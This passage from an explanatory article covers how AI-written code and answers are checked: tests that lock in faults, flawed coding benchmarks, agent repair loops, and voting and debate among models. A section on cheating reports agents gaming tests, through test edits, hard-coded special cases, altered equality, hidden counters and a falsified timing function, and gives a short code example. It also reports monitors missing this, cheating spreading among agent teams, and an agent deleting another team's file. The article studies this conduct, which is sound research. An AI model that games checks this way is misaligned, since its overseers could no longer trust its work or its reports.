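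Naziri and colleagues later ran the agent with newer models on ten larger programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC, and filed 180 reports. Other people had independently reported 44 of these faults. Of the remaining 136, maintainers confirmed 65, rejected 3, and had not yet replied about the rest. Most of the faults were wrong results, which a search for crashes would miss. Crash-hunting tools are still useful, since one built for compilers found 23 crashes that the agent missed, while the agent found 4 that the tool missed.

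Different models also find different faults. *PBT-Bench* (2026) planted faults in Python libraries and kept those that the libraries' own tests missed. The best agent found 83% of these faults, and eight models together found nearly all of them.

### Tests that protect a fault

Many tools keep a model-written test only if it passes on the current code. If the code is wrong, the test may then require the wrong behaviour. Charoosaei and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 145 past changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, planted faults that the existing tests missed, and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, write tests for the faulty code.

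Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed with the fault and failed once the researchers removed it. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault by failing until it was removed, and an ordinary tool would have discarded these tests because they failed on the current code. One planted fault in SciPy reversed a check for a missing setting, so a normal call produced an error, and the model wrote a test that required that error.

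Such tests make a fault harder to fix, because they fail when someone corrects the code. Between 83% and 91% of them still enforced the faulty behaviour at the end of the project history the researchers followed, typically several months later. A stronger model might write fewer of them, but a tool that keeps only passing tests will never keep one that reveals a fault already in the code.

One remedy is to hide the code and have the model work from a written requirement. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) tried this with five older models on ten real bugs. The expected results in the models' tests agreed with the requirement more often than with the program's actual behaviour, although ten bugs are too few to show how well this works in general.

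### OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks

Tests can also reject correct programs. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of coding ability, contains 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and has to change the code to solve it. The change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, which developers wrote to check the original solution. Those tests may reject a different solution that is just as good.

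OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 tries. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious defects in 59.4% of them:

| Defect | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions |
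| Tests check features outside the description | 18.8% | The original change fixed three problems, but the description covers only one |
| Other | 5.1% | – |

These 82 tasks make up 16% of the full benchmark. The audit could not show how many of the other tasks were defective. It covered only tasks that a model often failed, so it was likely to find mostly false rejections. Tasks with tests that are too weak would rarely enter the sample, because models tend to pass those tests even with wrong solutions.

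Tests that are too strict can also reward models for what they remember. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the option from the software's release notes.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and panels of five engineers judged 249 broken. The two reviews differed most on weak tests, which were the main defect in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents and 9.4%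 according to the engineers.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired 391 of the tasks and removed 89, which together make up two thirds of the benchmark. This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because many of the repairs only changed how the grading software ran. In 141 tasks, the tests required something that the instructions didn't state. The team usually added the missing requirement to the instructions. A second engineer who hadn't seen the original task then had to pass the tests by following the new instructions. Another 34 tasks had inadequate tests. One required a cache, which stores results for later use, but a cache that never stored anything would have passed its tests. On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks.

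Strict tests are also common in the tasks that companies and researchers use to train coding models. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of such tasks. When a test looked too strict, AI agents wrote a different solution that followed the description, and the researchers counted the test as defective only if it rejected that solution. They found defective tests in 55% of 2,001 tasks. Models decided whether each alternative solution was reasonable, so the true figure may be somewhat lower. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspicious tests without seeing the verdicts and agreed that 33 required something the model couldn't have known.

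Tasks with defective tests are easy to mistake for hard ones. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those a small model never solved had a defective test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Adding one sentence to the description of one task raised the model's success rate from zero to seven out of eight tries. Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 to 2.7 percentage points higher on other benchmarks than models trained on the same number of original tasks of similar difficulty.

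## Repairing code until the tests pass

A coding agent is a language model that can open files, change them and run commands. When a test fails, the agent can read the error message, change the code and run the tests again until they pass. This often leads to a repair that the model would have missed on its first try. But as with any imperfect checker, every attempt is another chance for a wrong repair to pass.

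### What each stage catches

A full repair has six stages:

1. The agent reproduces the failure, usually by writing a test that fails on the current code. This filters out reports of faults that don't exist or that someone has already fixed.
2. It locates the fault by following the error message back through the code. This rules out most of the program, although the line that fails is often not the line that is wrong.
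3. It proposes a patch, which is a change to the code. Patches that aren't valid code fail as soon as the program starts.
4. It runs the new test, which must now pass. This filters out patches that have no effect on the reported problem.
5. It runs the old tests, which must still pass. This filters out patches that break something else, provided a test covers it.
6. A person or another model reviews the patch, looking for changes that pass for the wrong reason or that would be hard to maintain.

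If a patch fails at any of the last three stages, the agent goes back to the second or third stage with the new information. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified leave out the review.

A patch can pass both the new test and the old ones and still leave the fault in place. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, give an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy refuses to create a point with an imaginary coordinate. Users found that when they switched off automatic evaluation, it also refused ordinary points such as (1, 2). In simplified form, these are the original check, an AI tool's patch and the developers' own fix:

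```python
# Original check
if im(a):
    raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")

# The AI tool's patch
if evaluate and im(a):
    raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")

# The developers' fix
if im(a).is_zero is False:
    raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")
```

The function `im` gives the imaginary part of a number. With evaluation off, its result counted as true in Python even when the imaginary part was zero, so the check rejected every point. The developers fixed this by explicitly checking whether the imaginary part is zero. The AI tool's patch skips the check when evaluation is off. With this patch, the point (1, 2) works and the failing test passes, but SymPy also accepts points with imaginary coordinates. A test that tried to create such a point with evaluation off would have caught the mistake, but the benchmark had none.

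### A warning from 2015

Automatic repair is older than language models. GenProg, the best-known early system, made random changes to a program and favoured the versions that passed the most tests. Its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 faults in real software. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those patches, and patches from two similar systems, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*.

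| System | Repairs reported | Faults with a patch that passed when the tests were run properly | Faults with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

Most of the reported repairs didn't give the right output on the test inputs. Some tests checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, so a patch could pass by making the program stop early. Few of the patches that did give the right outputs were correct. GenProg produced 110 patches that gave the right outputs, but 104 of them amounted to deleting a piece of the program or making it exit early. Some deleted security checks and opened new vulnerabilities.

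Qi and colleagues built Kali, the last system in the table, to make this point. Kali can only remove functionality, for example by deleting a line or making a condition always true, and it did at least as well as the other three.

GenProg produced no patches when it was rerun with better tests that caught its wrong ones, possibly because the correct patches were beyond the changes it could make. The tests also gave GenProg very little guidance, because most of the faulty programs failed only one. With only one failing test, a changed version either passed everything or was no better than the original, so the search had no partial success to build on. A language model can learn more from a failure because it reads the error message and the code.

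### What maintainers would accept

Language models write much better patches than GenProg did, but a patch that passes the tests may still not be good enough to use. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared test results with the judgment of maintainers, who decide which changes enter an open-source project. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They weren't told whether a patch came from a person or a model.

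Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, compared with 35 points without it. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

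The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. It remained even when METR counted a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. This assumption looks doubtful because OpenAI audited the same benchmark and found that many of its tests were too strict. But when METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 tasks, they found a valid patch for only one task. The patches weren't a random sample, but allowing for false rejections at that rate made little difference to METR's results.

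Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't fix the problem, because it broke other code, or because the code was poor, for example if it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons mean that the tests accepted a wrong answer. Over time, a larger share of rejections were for poor code. Maintainers accepted hardly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now had only style problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Claude models.

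These results don't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks that better instructions could have prevented many of the problems. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use, and the problems they worked on were old and came from only three of the benchmark's twelve projects.

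The study included no models from 2026, and the newest ones are much stronger. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, thinks rapid progress can soon close even large gaps like this one, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR found weak evidence that acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but the result depended on the choice of models.

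### Comparing a patch with the reference fix

A maintainer's decision depends on taste as well as correctness. Wang and colleagues measured correctness more directly by taking AI patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified and running them on the same inputs as the developers' own fixes. The patches came from three AI tools.

The researchers first found that the benchmark scored patches using only the test files that the developers had changed when they fixed the fault. Of the patches that passed, 7.8% failed when the researchers ran all of each project's tests.

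To find differences that the existing tests missed, they then gave a language model both patches and had it write tests that would pass with one and fail with the other. The model found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference doesn't prove that a patch is wrong, because the problem description may allow more than one behaviour, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. For many of the others, the description was too vague to determine whether the patch was correct.

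From this they estimated that about 11% of passing patches were wrong, which raised the tools' scores by about 6 percentage points. Those scores averaged roughly 58%, so the tools failed to produce a passing patch for about 42% of the tasks and produced a wrong patch that passed for another 6%. If the tests never rejected a correct patch, they accepted about one wrong patch in eight, so *a* in the acceptance formula was about 0.13.

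That figure is far lower than the share of patches METR's maintainers would have rejected, partly because they also rejected correct patches for poor style. The researchers also counted only patches they were certain were wrong, so the true figure may be higher.

This method needs a correct fix to compare against, so it can improve a benchmark but can't check a repair to a fault that nobody has fixed. Without a correct fix, an agent can still compare how the program behaves before and after its own patch, and a reviewer can ask whether each change was intended. In Wang's sample, about a quarter of the differences arose because the AI patch changed more behaviour than the developers' fix did.

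### Passing the tests by cheating

The wrong SymPy patch may have been an honest mistake, but reward hacking also produces patches that pass and are wrong. The simplest method is special-casing, in which the program recognises a test's input and returns the answer the test expects:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    if n == 7:
        return False    # one test wrongly expects this
    return n > 1 and all(n % d for d in range(2, n))
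```

The function gives the right answer for every number except 7, which is prime. Nothing in a description of prime numbers justifies the special case, so its only purpose is to satisfy the faulty test.

It is usually hard to tell how often agents cheat, because a cheating patch and a real repair both pass the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) got around this by changing the tests to contradict the task descriptions, so that no honest program could pass. They used 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 short programming problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench. One version of the tests changed a single expected result, and the other added a test that contradicted an existing one, so that the same input had to give two different results. The instructions told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong.

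GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed result and on 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the short problems with one changed result, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. Across the eight models, cheating took four forms:

- Editing the tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed a test's condition and added a comment explaining why the new one was right.
- Special-casing, as in the example above.
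- Changing what "equal" means. GPT-5 created an error code that counted as equal to any text, so it matched two different expected values at once.
- Keeping a hidden count. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a function count its calls so that it could give a different answer to the same question the second time.

On the tasks with contradictory tests, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used all four methods. Agents can also interfere with the scoring. Zhong and colleagues cite a case in which METR found that o3 had altered a clock function to falsify a program's speed measurements.

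Another model can read a record of the agent's work and look for cheating, but this is unreliable on large tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 was supposed to stop a program from using two outdated settings. A faulty test passed only if the program gave an outdated setting priority, so the agent kept that behaviour and called it "backward compatibility". The reviewing model accepted this explanation, and the agent may have believed it too. The cheating rate therefore measures how often agents broke the instructions, whether or not they meant to deceive.

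### What reduces cheating

Zhong and colleagues also tested several remedies. The table shows results for the tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
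| An option to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

The strictest instructions told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. This nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems but had much less effect on large ones. For large problems, it worked better to let the agent end the task immediately by submitting a set phrase asking for human help, though this option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

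Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks because they had less information. Making the tests read-only prevented agents from editing them and restored most of the lost performance on ordinary tasks, although agents could still special-case inputs. Allowing one attempt instead of several reduced average cheating on contradictory tasks from 38% to 33%, but it also reduced average success on ordinary tasks from 83% to 80%.

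Some newer models cheat far less. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares 20 models on 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates aren't comparable with those from *ImpossibleBench*, because the tracker covers more than coding tests and its tasks are ordinary ones that an agent could complete honestly. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

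The differences between versions suggest that developers can reduce cheating substantially. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. All of Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in fewer than 20%. But the estimates are rough because there were so few scenarios, and the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be between 1.2% and 7.8%.

A low cheating rate for one agent working alone may not hold for a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested six leading models in teams whose agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated when the record was empty, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. After seeing an AI reviewer reject a cheat, 34% still cheated. Agents also carried the cheating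 over to new problems. It would therefore be better to remove rejected cheats from a repair team's shared record than to leave them there marked as rejected.

Instructions can only forbid the kinds of cheating their author has thought of. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tests whether such instructions also prevent other kinds. The benchmark plants loopholes in ordinary coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, without relying on a model's judgment.

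Other kinds of cheating leave no trace in the code. NIST, the US standards agency, found that agents had solved some benchmark tasks, including some in SWE-bench Verified, by getting information they weren't supposed to have. Such a patch may be correct, but it doesn't show that the agent could repair a fault with no available solution.

### Repairing security faults

The loop works best on faults that make a program crash or misuse its memory. Many security faults are of this kind, and the agent can find them without knowing the right output. After the repair, it can rerun the program on the input that caused the crash to check whether the problem is gone.

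ClearView, which predates language models, did better on security faults than GenProg did on general ones. It observed a program during normal use and learned conditions that always held. When an attack broke one of these conditions, it created patches to enforce it. Qi and colleagues concluded that ClearView had successfully patched nine of the ten vulnerabilities in its evaluation and that at least four of the patches were fully correct.

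DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested modern systems in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched open-source software for faults and repaired them without human help. A patch had to stop the original input from triggering the fault and also pass tests of the program's normal functions. Together, the systems found 54 faults planted by the organisers and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 faults already in the software and supplied patches for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

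Tests of normal functions are essential because the easiest way to stop a crash is to remove the feature that causes it, as GenProg's patches did. Even a patch that passes these tests may stop the crash without fixing the underlying mistake, which may be in a different part of the code from where the program crashed.

When Google DeepMind introduced its repair agent CodeMender in October 2025, it described a crash whose report pointed to a program writing outside its reserved memory, but the cause was a mistake in how the program kept track of nested elements while reading a file. CodeMender uses debuggers and other analysis tools to find the cause of a bug, then checks that a patch hasn't changed anything it shouldn't. People review every patch before it goes to a project's maintainers. In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some with millions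 of lines of code. In April 2026 Anthropic began a related effort, Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview to secure their own software.

CodeMender can also protect code without finding each fault separately. In libwebp, a widely used image library, it added annotations that tell the compiler how much memory each piece of data occupies. The compiler then inserts checks that stop the program if it tries to access memory outside those limits. Attackers had used a fault of this kind in libwebp to break into iPhones in 2023. According to Google DeepMind, the annotations would have made that fault impossible to exploit, along with most similar faults in the annotated parts of the library.

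## Voting and discussion among several models

Many questions have no proof checker or test suite. A common substitute is to collect several answers, either by sampling one model repeatedly or by asking several models, and take the most frequent one. A vote compares the answers only with one another, so it can't catch a mistake that most of them share.

### When a majority beats its members

The French mathematician Condorcet analysed majority votes in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two answers, each voter is right with the same probability, and they err independently. If that probability is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as voters are added. If it is below one half, adding voters pushes the majority's accuracy towards zero.

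If five independent voters are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. There are ten ways to pick which three are right, so exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 30.9%. Exactly four are right 36.0% of the time, and all five are right 16.8% of the time. If each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time.

| Each voter's accuracy | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
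|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that a large enough vote almost always succeeds if the right answer is more likely than any other single answer. For example, if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the right answer will very likely win with enough votes. But if the same model gives one wrong answer 45% of the time, adding votes makes that wrong answer more likely to win.

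Voters who share misconceptions are also worth less than their number suggests. Let *n* be the number of votes, *r* the average correlation between the errors of two voters, and σ² the variance of a single vote, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The average of the votes then has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For *m* independent votes it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, a formula that Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, derive for groups of models:

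*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten voters with *r* = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent votes. An unlimited number would count as only 1/*r*, or 2.

### How often models make the same mistake

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another set of questions, which usually had ten options each and were answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Replacing weak models with stronger ones in a vote therefore makes the individual votes more accurate but less independent.

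Shared errors can make a vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so a right answer lost the vote on about 14% of questions.

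Kohli (2026) measured the effective number of votes directly in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 items in each of four collections. In two of the collections, the models had to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Task | Effective votes (of 9) | Best single model | Vote of all nine | Predicted vote if errors were independent |
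|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.2 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.4 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| More plausible of two explanations | 2.5 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Better of two chatbot responses | 2.0 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On the first set, all nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike, and more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes hardly helped.

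Comparing a vote with the best single model is a strict test, because identifying that model requires questions with known answers. On the first set, the nine models averaged about 67.5%, so the vote beat the average member by more than four points. A panel can also beat its best member, as in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product data for online shops. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but their joint verdict was better than that of any single combination. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. In Kohli's panel, family made much less difference, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies.

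### Voting on every step of a long task

Voting works much better on small steps, where a model rarely errs and its errors are mostly accidents. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER that holds a vote on every step. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. MAKER handles each move as follows:

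1. A model receives the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and gives the next move and the new position.
2. The software discards the answer if it is too long or in the wrong format.
3. The software keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other.
4. It passes the winning position to a fresh call of the model, which makes the next move.

Suppose each vote is right with probability *p* and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. Swapping its right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The first has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the second. This is true of every such pair, so a step fails with probability

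(1 − *p*)^*k* / ( *p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k* )

For a model that is right 99% of the time on each step, the lead makes an enormous difference:

| Required lead *k* | Chance that a step fails | Average votes per step | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | almost zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 2.0 | almost zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 3.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 99% |

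Each one-vote increase in the required lead makes a failure about 99 times rarer and adds about one vote per step. MAKER counts the votes with ordinary software, whereas von Neumann's design for unreliable vacuum tubes needed thousands of copies, partly because he had to build the vote-counting circuits from the same unreliable parts.

For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model that made roughly one error per thousand steps when its answers were a normal length. With *k* = 3, MAKER completed the puzzle without a mistake.

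The method needs a task that someone already knows how to divide into short steps. Here the prompt contained the whole strategy, and a short conventional program could also have solved the puzzle. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, two calls would hardly ever agree on all of them, and each move would cost more than 10,000 times as much by the paper's cost formula.

Errors must also be nearly independent, because the whole run fails if most votes are wrong on even one step. In two trial runs on 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong both times. But in the full run, before any answers were discarded, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than chance would explain. These shared errors often occurred in long, confused or badly formatted answers. Discarding such answers removed some of the errors, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

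*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) applies voting to arithmetic. A model computes an MD5 hash, a kind of fingerprint for a file, in 196 dependent steps, and three samples vote on each operation. Most operations come out right, and the typical error is to add correctly but then subtract the wrong multiple of 2^32. If two of the three samples made the same error, the wrong result would win the vote.

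### Letting the models read each other's answers

A vote ignores the reasoning behind the answers. In multi-model discussion, which papers usually call multi-agent debate, the models read that reasoning and can change their minds. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the standard procedure in 2023:

1. Each model answers the question independently and explains its reasoning.
2. Each model reads the others' responses, or summaries if they are long, and gives an updated answer.
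3. The second step repeats for a fixed number of rounds, often two.
4. The most common final answer wins.

Unlike judged debate, this procedure has no separate judge. It ends with a vote, so comparing it with a single model's answer mixes the effect of discussion with the effect of voting. A fairer comparison is with a vote on the answers from step 1.

Choi and his co-authors made that comparison on seven sets of questions, using five copies of the same model and several forms of discussion. The table gives each model's average accuracy with the form of discussion that worked best for it.

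| Model | One answer | Discussion, then a vote | Vote without discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, arithmetic accounts for the whole difference between the last two columns. The vote got 99% of the arithmetic questions right and the discussion got 76%, while both averaged about 73% on the other six sets. Longer discussions did worse. After five rounds of the same form of discussion, Qwen averaged 70.5%, lower than with a single answer.

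Choi and colleagues explain this by modelling each participant's belief as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. A participant answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back, then adds one ball of the matching colour for every answer it receives, including its own. Suppose five participants each start with 6 balls for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five answers in the first round are right, and each urn then holds 9 balls for the right answer out of 15, which is still 60%.

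In a single discussion, the share of right balls rises to 73% if all five answer correctly and falls to 40% if all five are wrong. But the expected share never changes, which makes the process a martingale. In Choi's experiments, the average accuracy of the individual participants was indeed nearly flat from round to round.

Discussion can even make the final vote slightly less accurate. In this example, a majority of the five models is right 68.3% of the time before the discussion and 67.5% of the time after one round. Accuracy falls because all the models have seen the same answers, so their errors are no longer independent.

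The argument assumes that participants count answers without judging them. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares it with a theorem by Hu and colleagues, who start from different assumptions and prove that discussion can beat a vote. Whether discussion helps therefore depends largely on whether real models can tell a good argument from a bad one.

### Right answers that don't survive

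Discussion among models often fails to improve the accuracy of their answers. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten different groups of three models, drawn from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B, on common-sense, general-knowledge and school mathematics questions. Compared with a vote on the first answers, two rounds of discussion lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and question type. All ten groups did worse on common-sense questions, but six improved on school mathematics. The largest drop was on general-knowledge questions, where a group of one Llama and two Mistrals went from 40% to 28%. Many of the other changes were small enough to be chance.

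When models changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues suspected that training had taught the models to be agreeable, so they changed the instructions to promise a reward for each correct answer. This didn't reliably reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases it increased them.

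Discussion did no better when the models acted as checkers. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 small models judge whether other models' solutions were correct against a reference answer. The best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right on 89.55% of nearly 65,000 judgments. The best of the ten possible three-member juries drawn from the top five judges scored 89.61%. That gain was smaller than the margin of error, and the jury used about three times the computing.

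Laddha and colleagues found that letting three judges criticise each other's verdicts lowered accuracy in every arrangement they tried. The best discussion, among three copies of one model, scored 87.0%, while that model alone scored 87.8%. With three different models, the best result was 3.3 points below the strongest member. The researchers suggest that a confident mistake can spread easily because the other judges have little to examine in a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". They tested only one discussion procedure and only small models.

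### When discussion beats a vote

For discussion to beat a vote, it has to rescue more right answers than it spoils. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, divide the net gain into three parts:

net gain = *HR* + *NI* − *VL*

- *H* is the share of questions on which someone has the right answer but the vote is wrong, and *R* is the fraction of these that discussion rescues.
- *N* is the share on which nobody starts with the right answer, and *I* is the fraction on which discussion finds it.
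- *V* is the share on which the vote is right, and *L* is the fraction of these that discussion spoils.

The share of questions the vote gets right (*V*) is usually much larger than the share only a minority gets right (*H*), so even a low rate of damage to correct votes can lower accuracy substantially. Suppose *V* is 75%, *H* is 10%, and discussion never finds a new answer. If discussion overturns 4% of the correct votes, accuracy falls by 3 points. To make up that loss, the group must switch to the minority's answer on 30% of the questions where only the minority is right.

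Zhao and colleagues tested whether models can recognise a right answer. They took questions on which a group had proposed both right and wrong answers, and changed only the messages that one participant received. Three messages supporting the right answer raised the participant's accuracy from 33% to 66% on average. To test whether this was mere conformity, they also removed the answers from the messages and left only the reasoning. Correct reasoning moved the participant further towards the right answer than wrong reasoning of the same length, for both models and both sets of questions. The urn model leaves out this ability to recognise right answers.

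Discussion improved accuracy modestly. Across four groups of models and five sets of questions, a vote followed by a model's review gave the right answer 76.5% of the time when applied to the first answers and 78.5% after three rounds of discussion. But on one set of mathematics problems, all four groups built on the OLMo model ended up less accurate than their original vote, even though some participants had right answers that the vote had missed.

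Accuracy also depends on which models take part. Zhao and colleagues made many slightly altered copies of a model and chose four that tended to succeed on different questions. Discussions among these four were 1 to 2 points more accurate on average than ordinary discussions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) also recommends varied first answers, because at least one is then more likely to be right. It proves that expected accuracy rises during a discussion if participants state how confident they are and give more weight to confident answers, provided that confident answers are more likely to be right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reaches a similar result for models trained to criticise answers well.

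Nguyen and colleagues changed what the participants read. Before each round, another model picks out the responses that disagree most with each other and with the current majority, and only these go to the participants. The prompts also include the last vote and a measure of how certain each response was. On six sets of questions, this did better on average than either a vote or an ordinary discussion:

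| Model | Vote | Ordinary discussion | Discussion with selected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4% | 54.3% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3% | 72.2% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5% | 68.9% | 71.1% |

With Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary discussion scored slightly higher than voting here but lower in Choi's tests. Differences of a point or two evidently depend on the questions and the set-up. All these models are small by current standards, and stronger ones may be better at judging arguments.

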